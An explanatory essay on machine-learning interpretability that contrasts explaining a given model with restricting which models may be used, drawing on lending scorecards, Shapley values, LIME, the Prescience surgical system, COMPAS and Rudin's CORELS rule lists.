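# Whether interpretability serves understanding a model or selecting which models may be used

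## Two aims behind the demand for interpretability

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which people can follow how a model gets from its inputs to its output. It matters most when the output affects someone's life, as when a bank decides whether to lend or a hospital decides whom to admit. People want interpretability for two aims, understanding and selection. Those with the understanding aim already have a model and want to find out what it relies on. Those with the selection aim haven't settled on a model and want to use interpretability as a test of which models anyone may use. An explanation can fully meet one aim and be useless for the other.

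### Kinds of prediction model

A prediction model is a rule that uses facts about a case to estimate something not yet known. For example, a lender's model uses an applicant's records to estimate the risk of default. In machine learning, a computer program works the rule out from past cases with known outcomes, a step called training. The training data are pairs (x, y), where x lists the inputs for one case and y is its outcome. The model is a function f, and f(x) is its prediction. If the outcomes are categories, such as "repaid" and "defaulted", f is a classifier.

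The scorecard is the easiest kind of model to follow. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for bank examiners, describes how lenders build one. The developer collects records of past accounts, normally at least 1,000 good ones and 1,000 bad ones, along with about 750 rejected applicants. The developer then looks for the few characteristics that best distinguish good accounts from bad. A characteristic is a question, such as what type of residence the applicant has, and an attribute is one possible answer. Each attribute earns points, and the lender refuses applicants whose total score falls below a cut-off.

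Doctors use scorecards too. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives one for sleep apnea that adds 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and 2 more at 40, and subtracts 6 for being female. A total above 1 is a positive screen. A 65-year-old woman of normal weight with hypertension scores 2 and screens positive; without hypertension she would score −2. Anyone can add up the points and see what would change the result.

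A decision tree is a branching series of conditions, such as "more than two late payments?". Each answer leads to another condition until the path ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. A person can follow a prediction by reading one path. Boosted trees are harder to follow because training builds many small trees in turn, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model's output is their sum. A person can read any single tree, but the same input may appear in hundreds of them, in different combinations. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions. Watson (2021) points out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics* that thousands or millions of parameters may lie between input and prediction, and that nobody could follow them all.

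This is not a fixed ranking. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposes a strict test of whether a person could take the inputs and the parameters and work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails that test, as does a very deep tree, while a small enough neural network might do better than either. A short model can also be obscure if its inputs are so heavily engineered that no reader can interpret them.

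### Measuring accuracy

The obvious measure of accuracy, the share of correct decisions, works badly for risk scores. If 5 percent of borrowers default, a model that approves everyone is right 95 percent of the time. A common alternative is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve in question plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of actual defaulters that the model catches against the share of good borrowers that it wrongly flags. The area beneath it has a simpler meaning. Pick one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the model gave the defaulter the higher risk, with ties counting half:

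AUC = P(f(x⁺) > f(x⁻)) + ½ P(f(x⁺) = f(x⁻))

where x⁺ is the defaulter and x⁻ the borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. With two defaulters and three repayers there are six pairs, and a model that orders five of them correctly has an AUC of about 0.83.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, so a model can have a high AUC while its stated risks are all far too low. The FDIC treats matching scores to actual default rates as a separate task, called calibration. AUC also depends on who is in the sample. Rudin and colleagues mention a case from fertility medicine in which the reported AUC was too high because the sample included many obvious cases. Small differences in AUC therefore need careful interpretation.

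### A model, an explanation of it, and an explanation of the world

An interpretable model is one whose form the developer has limited so that people can follow it. A post-hoc explanation is a simpler description of a finished model's behaviour, produced by a separate method. People usually want one for a black-box model, which Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines as one that is either too complicated for anyone to comprehend or proprietary. Neither an interpretable model nor a post-hoc explanation is an account of why borrowers default or patients die. Rudin notes that "explanation" in this literature refers to how a model works, not how the world works, and she thinks the word is misleading partly for that reason.

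A well-known medical case shows how much the two aims can differ. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because doctors treated asthmatics so aggressively that fewer of them died. Saying that asthma lowers the predicted risk therefore described the model accurately, but concluding that asthma protects against pneumonia would have been false and dangerous. A hospital that used the model to decide who got urgent care would have denied asthmatics the treatment that had lowered their risk.

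A readable model does not remove this problem, though it may help a doctor spot it. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the inputs also include old age or a weak immune system. Someone who reads every weight can still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that explaining a model can differ from explaining the data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four facts about each person in a US health survey, deliberately excluding body mass index. They then divided credit for the predictions among the variables using Shapley values, an averaging method with two variants. One variant gave body mass index no credit because the model never used it, while the other gave it some because it correlates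 with inputs the model did use. They think the choice of variant depends on the question. A refused loan applicant needs an answer that is true to the bank's model, whereas a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any one model and wants an answer that is true to the data.

### The two aims, stated precisely

When the aim is understanding, someone already has a model f and wants a description of it. The description has to be true of f, or close enough for the purpose, and the person who asked for it has to be able to use it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish local explanations, which give the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a particular loan application, from global explanations, which give the patterns that hold in general.

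Under the selection aim, someone has a set of candidate models and seeks a rule for which of them to allow. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, write the candidates as a set H and the allowed ones as a subset H_I. Training then means finding the model in H_I that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Rudin and colleagues give a more general version, in which the developer looks for the f that minimises

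(average error of f on the training data) + C × (interpretability penalty of f), subject to an interpretability constraint on f.

The constraint rules some models out, while the penalty only makes them less likely to be chosen. For decision trees, the penalty might be the number of leaves, and the constant C sets how much extra error the developer will accept in exchange for one fewer leaf. FICO, which produces the best-known US credit scores, was pursuing the selection aim when it chose logistic regression, a weighted sum of inputs converted into a probability, and gave interpretability as a reason. Lipton cites the company's own technical report for this.

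| | Understanding aim | Selection aim |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The model | The set of candidates and the standard they must meet |
| Who judges | The person with the question, such as an applicant, a doctor or an auditor | Whoever can forbid a model, such as a regulator or a bank's own risk office |
| When | After training, often one decision at a time | Before use, and even before training if the rule concerns only the model's form |
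| What counts as failure | The description is false of the model, or its reader cannot use it | The rule admits a model it should have stopped, or stops one it should have admitted |

Much technical work takes the left-hand column for granted. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a history of the field that shares its title with the survey by Rudin and colleagues, concentrates on settings where the trained model and the data are "given and fixed".

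The table understates how hard it is to decide who judges interpretability. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) argues that anyone who calls a system interpretable should say to whom, since people in different roles have different beliefs and goals. This is compatible with the aim of understanding a model, because each person can get a different description of it, but a rule about which models to allow has to give one answer for everybody. Dziugaite and colleagues assume a yes-or-no verdict on every candidate model, and they admit that this leaves out disagreement between judges and judgments about single predictions. They also require that the verdict not depend on the training data, because their mathematical results fail otherwise.

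*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) lists the standard complaints against post-hoc explanations and interpretable models separately. The first list faults explanations as statements that are necessarily wrong somewhere, that people have to take on trust, and that recipients never understand quite as the explainer meant. The second faults interpretability as a requirement that is subjective, can make training harder, and does not by itself secure the ends people want it for.

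Post-hoc explanations and interpretable models can each serve either aim. A regulator could use post-hoc explanations for selection by allowing any model, however complicated, that some simple model imitates closely enough. Dziugaite and colleagues include a rule of this sort among their examples. A scorecard is an interpretable model, and a person who only wants to understand one already in use can read it.

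### An invented lending example

Suppose a bank has two models for personal loans. (The case is invented, numbers included.) One is a boosted-tree model with 400 trees and an AUC of 0.80, and this is the one the bank uses. The other is a scorecard with an AUC of 0.78 and a cut-off of 75 points:

| Characteristic | Weaker record | Stronger record |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | Under 3 years: 5 | 3 years or more: 25 |
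| Card balances as a share of limits | Half or more: 20 | Less than half: 25 |
| Late payments in the past two years | Any: 10 | None: 30 |
| Time in current job | Under a year: 5 | A year or more: 10 |

An applicant has two years of credit history, card balances at 80 percent of her limits, no late payments and three years in her job. The boosted-tree model puts her risk of default at 12 percent. The bank refuses anyone above 10 percent, so it refuses her.

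She asks why. The bank's staff run the model again on altered copies of her record. With balances at 40 percent of her limits, the estimate drops to 8 percent, low enough for approval. A longer credit history makes no difference. So they tell her that her card balances were too high and that the bank would have approved her at 40 percent. This local explanation meets the understanding aim because it is true of the model and anyone with access to the model can check it. But it is almost no help to a regulator who has to decide whether banks may use such models, because many other models would have produced the same answer for this applicant, including one that marks down everybody from certain neighbourhoods.

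Suppose the bank instead offers the scorecard as a summary of what the 400 trees do. The two models give the same decision for 95 applicants in 100. The regulator allows at most six characteristics, requires whole-number points, and forbids extra points for a worse record. The scorecard meets these requirements, and the regulator can confirm that in a minute without looking at any applicants. This check is enough for the selection aim, but the approval covers only the scorecard, not the 400 trees.

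The scorecard is wrong as an explanation of the refusal. It gives the applicant 5 + 20 + 30 + 10 = 65 points. Lower balances would raise her score only to 70, which is still a refusal, while a third year of credit history would raise it to 85. She would conclude that she should wait a year, and the boosted-tree model would then reject her again. The two models reach the same decision for different reasons. Rudin warns that an explanation can reproduce a black box's predictions almost perfectly while using different features. If the bank made its lending decisions with the scorecard, the conflict would disappear, because one page would serve both the regulator and the applicant, but AUC would fall by 0.02.

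Neither document explains what causes default. The applicant could ask her card company to double her limits. Her balances would fall to 40 percent of the new limits without her repaying anything, and the model's estimate would fall to 8 percent, though she would be no better able to repay a loan. Lipton notes that real borrowers improve their credit scores this way.

### Early notice of the ambiguity

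Researchers noticed fairly early that "interpretability" was being used to mean too many things. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) attributes both Lipton's paper and Doshi-Velez and Kim's to a lack of consensus about what interpretability was and what it was for. Lipton had noticed that authors kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term. He found their motives "diverse and occasionally discordant" and concluded that the term covers several distinct ideas. His main division is between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from it. This division sorts techniques more than purposes, so it does not directly yield the two aims. But he does trace the demand for interpretability to a common source, which is that people care about things a score on test data leaves out, such as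 the ethics and legality of a hiring decision.

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to give an explanation in words a person can follow. This definition doesn't specify whether the model already exists. They come closer to the two aims when they describe how researchers support claims of interpretability. Some researchers show that a system is useful in an application and infer that it must be interpretable. Others declare a class of models interpretable, such as short rule lists, and then search for the best model in that class. This second approach pursues the selection aim but takes for granted its test of which models are interpretable. They judge that both approaches rest largely on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it".

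Their remedy was to run experiments with people. A researcher might show someone an explanation and a new input, then ask them to predict the model's output. The same test works whether the explanation is post-hoc or is the model itself. They considered proxies such as the size of a decision tree most appropriate once experiments of this kind had validated them. By that standard, a regulator who limits trees to five leaves should have evidence that people can follow trees of that size and start to lose track of larger ones.

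## The case for keeping the most accurate model and explaining it

Many people who want to understand a model would not give up any accuracy to do so. Errors in a credit model can lead a lender to turn away someone who would have repaid, or to lend to someone who then defaults. Errors in a medical model can cause a patient to miss a treatment or have an unnecessary one. These errors do the same harm whether or not anyone understands the model. A bank or hospital should therefore use the most accurate model it can build and explain it to whoever has a question. On this view, interpretability serves only to help people understand a model, and models should be selected for their accuracy.

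In lending, the errors affect a lot of people. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) puts the share of US consumers who may struggle to get affordable credit at roughly half, either because they have little credit history or because they have had trouble with past debts. FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests new lending methods, compared several models' predictions with what happened to accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. The best predictor, overall and in every subgroup, was a machine-learning model that combined credit-bureau records with data on the cash flowing through applicants' bank accounts. At most risk thresholds it also approved the most people overall. A machine-learning model with bureau records alone generally came second, so the method seems to matter as well as the extra data. If lenders had to use simpler and less accurate models, some people who would have repaid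 would probably not get loans. (Rudin would reply that a carefully built readable model usually does just as well.)

Developers in medicine have often given up accuracy for interpretability. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, complain that clinical projects "retreat to simpler interpretable (e.g., linear) models" because doctors can't act on predictions they can't interpret. They would rather use a separate method to explain the predictions. A hospital can then replace the predictor with a better one without changing the kind of display doctors see.

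### Different explanations for different people

A separate explanation can also vary with the person who wants it. Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) calls a model explainable to a person if it comes with an explanation that puts that person in a position to understand its decision. The same explanation may therefore work for a programmer but not for a loan applicant.

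A programmer looking for bugs often needs to understand very little of how a model works. Fleisher describes an image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies reliably until an explanation method called LIME showed that it was relying on snow in the background. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in the sum indicate which parts of the input mattered. The programmer could see that the classifier would fail on a wolf in a green field without following the whole computation.

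Nobody can explain a model well without knowing what the explanation is for, as Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) argue in *Unpacking the Black Box*. A refused loan applicant wants to know which changes she could make to get the loan. An anesthesiologist wants to know which causes of a patient's risk can still be corrected in the next few minutes. A biologist may care only about finding the right genes.

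### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

The most popular way to explain a single prediction is to give each input a share of the credit for it. The economist Lloyd Shapley worked out the arithmetic in 1953 to divide a joint gain fairly among the players who produced it. In machine learning, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the gain. SHAP, which appears throughout the medical literature, is a family of methods for estimating these shares.

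The calculation starts with none of the applicant's inputs known, so the best guess at the model's output is its average over all applicants. Her inputs are then revealed one at a time, in some order, and each input gets credit for the change in the expected output when it appears. The size of that change can depend on which inputs came earlier, so the calculation goes through every possible order and takes the average:

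φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over all M! orders R. S_R is the set of inputs that come before i in the order R, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. Within one order, the changes add up to the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction, so the Shapley values do too. If the average estimated risk is 5 percent and hers is 12 percent, her Shapley values add up to 7 percentage points.

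Ten inputs can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so software usually estimates the average from a sample of them. Lundberg and colleagues got stable estimates for thousands of inputs in under five seconds.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- The credits add up to the total.
- Two inputs with identical effects on v get equal credit.
- An input that never changes v gets none.
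- The credits for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate credits.

This proof only shows how to divide up v once somebody has chosen v, though people often cite it as a reason to trust Shapley values. A model that expects ten inputs can't produce an output from three, so whoever chooses v has to decide how to fill in the other seven.

### Two ways of filling in missing inputs

Chen and colleagues compared two variants of Shapley values that fill in missing inputs differently. The interventional method takes them from the general population, ignoring what the known inputs imply about them. The observational method uses values that fit the known inputs. If an applicant's known age is 20, the interventional method might assign her 30 years of credit history, while the observational method would assign her a short one.

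A very small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model's score equals input 1 and ignores input 2. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and their mean is 0. An applicant has −1 on both, so her score is −1. The expected score depends on what is known and how the rest is filled in:

| Known inputs | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 only | −1 | −1 |
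| Input 2 only | 0 | −1 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

In the interventional column, if input 1 comes first, the expected score falls from 0 to −1, and input 2 then changes nothing. If input 2 comes first, it changes nothing, and input 1 then lowers the score by 1. Both orders give the same result, so input 1's credit is −1 and input 2's is 0.

In the observational column, whichever input comes first lowers the expected score to −1, and the second adds nothing, because knowing one input is enough to know the other. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a credit of (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5.

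Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The interventional credits measure what the model uses. Changing input 2 while leaving input 1 alone would not change the score, so input 2 gets no credit. The observational credits measure what information the score carries. Anyone who knows the applicant's input 2 can work out her score exactly, and vice versa.

Now suppose input 2 is a protected trait such as ethnicity, coded −1 and +1 for two groups of equal size, and input 1 is a feature of the applicant's neighbourhood that matches it perfectly. The lender has left ethnicity out of the model, so ethnicity's interventional credit is zero, and the lender can truthfully say that the model never uses it. But the score separates the two groups completely, which a regulator worried about stand-ins for ethnicity would want to know. The regulator could take the observational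 credit of −0.5 as a warning. Chen and colleagues suggest using observational values to look for this kind of bias, though they add that simpler checks of correlation can also find stand-ins.

However, a regulator can't treat that −0.5 as proof that the lender used ethnicity, because a model that used only input 2, or the average of the two inputs, would produce the same observational credits. The size of the credits also depends on which other inputs are listed. With a third input identical to the other two, each credit would shrink to −1/3, although the score would reveal just as much about ethnicity as before.

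For the applicant, the interventional answer is usually the right one. US rules on credit scoring require a lender's stated reasons for a refusal to "relate only to those factors actually scored", as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes, and ethnicity was not scored. But computing interventional credits requires running the model on combinations that never occur, such as −1 on one input and +1 on the other, where nobody has checked how the model behaves. The credits can also change when the model is retrained. A new version that used input 2 instead of input 1 would make the same predictions for everyone, but the credits would switch from −1 and 0 to 0 and −1. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, a 2026 paper on emergency departments, warns doctors that credit can move between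 correlated inputs in this way.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on tasks meant to represent the two questions. For lending, they trained a logistic regression to predict default using records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value with each method, then set up to ten of them, in order, to the population average. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This mostly confirms what the formula implies, because for a linear model the interventional credit for an input is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the score moves when the input is set to the average.

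The other task used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational credits recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional credits did, because they gave credit to relevant genes the model had dropped. But the researchers got similar results in seconds by training a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes, whereas the observational calculation took six hours. So even when the goal is to learn about the world rather than the model, changing the model can be easier than changing the explanation.

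*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice between the two methods "a source of controversy" and computes both versions for a fairness test on US census data.

### Predicting low blood oxygen during surgery

Prescience, a system built by Lundberg and colleagues, is the best-known early attempt to put this position into practice. It predicts hypoxemia, a drop in blood oxygen that can harm the heart and brain, during surgery. According to the University of Washington (2018), where the team worked, the project took shape after anesthesiologists told the researchers that a prediction alone didn't satisfy them and they wanted to know why. The results appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in October 2018.

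The team used records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals to train and test boosted-tree models. One model estimated, before an operation began, the risk of hypoxemia at any point during it. Another estimated the risk for the next five minutes, using 3,905 inputs drawn from monitors, drug records and the patient's history. Each estimate came with interventional Shapley values. In one example, the patient's odds of hypoxemia are 2.4 times normal. A high body mass index multiplies the odds by 1.9, a low tidal volume (the amount of air in each breath) by 1.4 and other factors together by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplies them by 0.75. The anesthesiologist can't change the patient's weight at that point but may be able to improve the breathing.

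To test the system, Lundberg and colleagues replayed recorded operations to five anesthesiologists, who estimated the risk in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. Each doctor had help from Prescience on about half the cases. The AUCs were:

| | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

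This is good evidence that an accurate model can help doctors predict hypoxemia, at least on recorded cases, but it is not evidence that the explanations helped. Every doctor who saw the risk estimate also saw the reasons for it, so the estimate alone might account for the whole gain. The doctors also did worse with Prescience than Prescience did by itself. When they moved away from its estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. However, the explanations were meant to help doctors choose a treatment, and the experiment only measured how well the doctors predicted hypoxemia.

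Lundberg and colleagues also hoped that a doctor who saw the reasons for a low risk estimate would notice when it depended on the doctor's own actions. Anesthesiologists step in when a patient looks likely to run short of oxygen, so a model trained on their records can learn to call such patients safe, much as the pneumonia model rated asthmatics as low-risk. The team couldn't remove these cases because the records didn't always show when a doctor had stepped in.

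The complex model improved accuracy more when there was more data. Boosted trees clearly beat a linear model at predictions during surgery, where the team had about 8 million moments to train on. The difference was small for predictions before surgery, where the team had about 42,000 procedures. The case for accepting a black box is therefore much stronger for the five-minute warnings during surgery.

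### Recent medical uses

Medical researchers now often use black-box models and explain their predictions. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. For one patient, the model predicted a risk of 0.84, of which 0.31 came from a high ratio of C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) to albumin (another blood protein). A doctor can check whether this makes medical sense, but the explanation doesn't show that lowering the ratio would save the patient.

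In a larger study, *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting postoperative hypotension*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict low blood pressure after surgery in people with type 2 diabetes. They had past records for 34,012 patients and gathered data on another 10,528 between 2023 and 2025. They call the model interpretable in the title, but a doctor can follow only the explanation added to the forest.

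Many of these explanations don't reach the person they are supposed to help. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of sepsis models, found explanations in 64 studies, but most were rankings of inputs across all patients, and few were linked to a treatment decision. Such a ranking may help a researcher check the model, but a doctor can't use it to learn why a particular patient is at risk. In anesthesia, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) found no prospective trial comparing AI with explanations to AI alone, a comparison that was also missing from the Prescience experiment eight years earlier.

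### Does a simple explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin's best-known objection is that an explanation can't match its model perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. So an explanation simpler than its model must be wrong somewhere. Rudin points out that if an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong 10 percent of the time, and people who can't tell when it is wrong have no good reason to trust it or the model.

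This argument works against explanations meant to imitate the whole model, but many explanations are meant to cover much less. In the invented lending example, the bank's explanation to the applicant about her card balances was exactly true, even though it left out almost everything else about the model.

Omissions can still mislead, as Shapley values show. The model whose score equals input 1 differs from one that gives −1 to everyone below zero and +1 to everyone above. But if the input is spread evenly around zero, an applicant at −1 gets a credit of −1 under both. If she then raises her input to −0.2, her score improves by 0.8 under the first model and doesn't change under the second. The credit was correct in both cases, but she couldn't tell from it whether raising her input would improve her score.

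Fleisher defends a harder case, explanations that are false in places. LIME represents a neural network as a weighted sum, which is nothing like how the network works, and the two sometimes give different predictions. Fleisher accepts this but argues that people can still learn something important about the network from the explanation. Scientists often use models that contain deliberate falsehoods, which they call idealizations. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as though its molecules never interacted. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects the result, and someone who learns the law understands gases better.

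The model in his other example is further from the truth. Vampire bats share blood with bats that failed to feed that night, and biologists explain this with a model in which sharing benefits a bat because others return the favour. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces without sex. Neither assumption is true of bats, but they remove complications that would hide the effect of returned favours.

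Fleisher thinks LIME simplifies in the same useful way. LIME gives no weight to inputs that make little difference near the applicant's record, even if a huge change in one of them would alter the decision. This distortion does no harm if the person asking has no use for what it leaves out. For example, an applicant who might raise her income a little doesn't need to know what would happen if it increased twentyfold.

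### Where the comparison with science breaks down

I think this reply succeeds against the claim that a simplified explanation can never be good enough.

It does not cover an explanation that gives the wrong reason. Fleisher himself says that a bank owes a refused applicant true reasons. If the bank says it refused her because of her income, that must be the actual reason.

Rudin gives an example of a false reason that fits the predictions well. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation model could imitate the predictions fairly accurately with the rule that a person is high-risk "because they are black". That rule replaces the model's reasons with one the model never used. Presenting observational Shapley values as reasons leads to the same mistake.

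Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that idealizations can be useful but wants evidence that a particular one is harmless. She describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The shortcut distorted what people wanted to know by attributing too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed it. The ideal gas law, by contrast, distorts only things that make no real difference to the result.

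One test Sullivan proposes is to remove the inputs that an explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the model still makes the same decision. She knew of no experiment that had done this for LIME or SHAP. Removing an input means replacing its value, so the earlier problem of how to choose the replacement returns. In the two-input example, suppose someone claims that input 2 was the reason for the score and input 1 was irrelevant. If input 1 is removed and filled in from input 2, the score is still −1, so the claim passes even though the model uses only input 1. Filling it in from the general population would reveal the error, because the score would average 0.

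Whether an idealization works also depends on its audience. Sullivan notes that the gas law works as one mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it departs from the truth. A loan applicant doesn't know enough about LIME to do the same. She can't settle the matter with a second method either, since, as Fleisher concedes, LIME and SHAP may rank different inputs as most important for the same decision.

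The reply is weakest when a regulator wants to use an explanation to decide whether a bank may use a model at all, because the regulator may be looking for a factor that made no difference to the applicant whose case is explained. If the bank would refuse an applicant wherever she lived, an explanation of the refusal can rightly leave out her neighbourhood, even if neighbourhood decides the outcome for thousands of other people.

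## The case for permitting only interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks a regulator in this position should stop looking for a better explanation and ask why the bank is using a black box at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2019), she argues that organisations should make such decisions with models people can read. On this view, selection comes first, and understanding follows because people can understand a readable model without a separate explanation.

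### Why Rudin objects to explained black boxes

Rudin argues, as discussed above, that an explanation simpler than its model must be wrong somewhere. She also thinks that correct explanations often leave out too much. A saliency map, a common kind of explanation in image recognition, highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. Either map shows which parts of the picture mattered but not how the network used them.

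The reasons given for refusing a loan can be incomplete in a similar way. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), which Rudin co-wrote, describes an imaginary lender that refuses someone for having too many open accounts, although it has lent to another person with the same number. Rudin would not be satisfied even with the exact answer in the invented lending example, that the bank would have approved the applicant with balances at 40 percent of her limits, because several different changes would usually reverse a refusal. One applicant may find it easier to pay off debt and another to find a better-paid job, and the bank rarely knows which. With a scorecard, the applicant could compare all the options herself.

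Rudin's next objection is that people struggle to combine a score with other information when they don't know what went into it. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to weigh that alongside the score themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is left out, which they could see if the model were public.

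COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin supposes that the people who fill in the survey make a mistake in 1 percent of entries. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 130 entries are right is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27 percent, so

P(at least one mistake) = 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

About 73 percent of the forms would contain a mistake, compared with 3 percent if there were three inputs. Rudin says typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes decided whether a person got bail. She considers this a kind of unfairness because two identical people could get different decisions by chance.

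Many single mistakes would hardly change a score built from 130 items, so fewer than 73 percent of scores would be badly wrong. One mistake in a three-input model, by contrast, can easily reverse the prediction. The calculation is also an argument against long forms, whether or not the model is a black box. A published scorecard with 130 questions would contain just as many typing errors, though a defendant could check the arithmetic.

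### Three rules that matched COMPAS

These objections would carry much less weight if the only alternative to COMPAS were a readable model that made far more mistakes. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, another team that included Rudin, looked for a better alternative. They used records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica had gathered for its own investigation of COMPAS. Their program, CORELS, produced this list:

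1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. A 22-year-old with three prior offences falls under rule 2, but at 24 the same person would fall under rule 4. Anyone can see that the list treats 19-year-old men and women differently, and can argue about whether a court should do that. On the Broward County data, Angelino and colleagues found that their rule lists were about as accurate as COMPAS, and Rudin reports that the two methods had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

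COMPAS may not be complicated, which weakens this result as evidence against complicated models. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could follow it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the courts gained no accuracy by accepting a secret model. The rule lists also did as well as random forests, which is better evidence about complexity. Angelino and colleagues warn against making policy with their lists, which don't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does.

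### How a computer finds a short model

The three rules look like something a court clerk might have made up, but they are the solution to a version of the selection formula given earlier, with λ in place of C. Rudin's version is to find the model that minimises

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

For a rule list, the size is the number of rules, not counting the final "otherwise". If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Suppose there are 1,000 people in the training data and the best lists of each length do as follows (the numbers are invented):

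| Rules | People misclassified | Error + 0.01 × rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 362 | 0.362 + 0.02 = 0.382 |
| 3 | 340 | 0.340 + 0.03 = 0.370 |
| 4 | 334 | 0.334 + 0.04 = 0.374 |

The third rule prevents 22 mistakes, more than the ten needed to justify it. The fourth prevents only six, so the three-rule list scores best. If λ were 0.005, preventing five mistakes would be enough, and the four-rule list would score best. The data don't determine λ, which depends on how much accuracy people will give up for a shorter list.

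There are far too many possible lists to try them all. CORELS can skip most of them because the first rule that matches a person determines the prediction for that person. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.370, and the program is considering lists that begin with two particular rules that misclassify 355 of the 1,000 people. No later rule can correct those mistakes, so every list that begins this way must score at least 0.355 + 0.02 = 0.375, and the program can discard them all. Once it has checked or discarded every list, it has proved that none scores better than the one it kept. This took less than a minute for the Broward County data.

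Angelino and colleagues call the proof a certificate of optimality. Older methods for building decision trees add one condition at a time and don't reconsider earlier choices, so when they produce a poor tree, nobody knows whether a good one exists. With a certificate, researchers can tell whether a good list exists, but only among lists made from the conditions they supplied, and only for the training data.

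### The two mandates

Rudin offers two possible rules for governments. The first is that, for certain high-stakes decisions, "no black box should be deployed" if there is an interpretable model "with the same level of performance". The second, which she describes as weaker, would require organisations that introduce black boxes to "report the accuracy of interpretable modeling methods".

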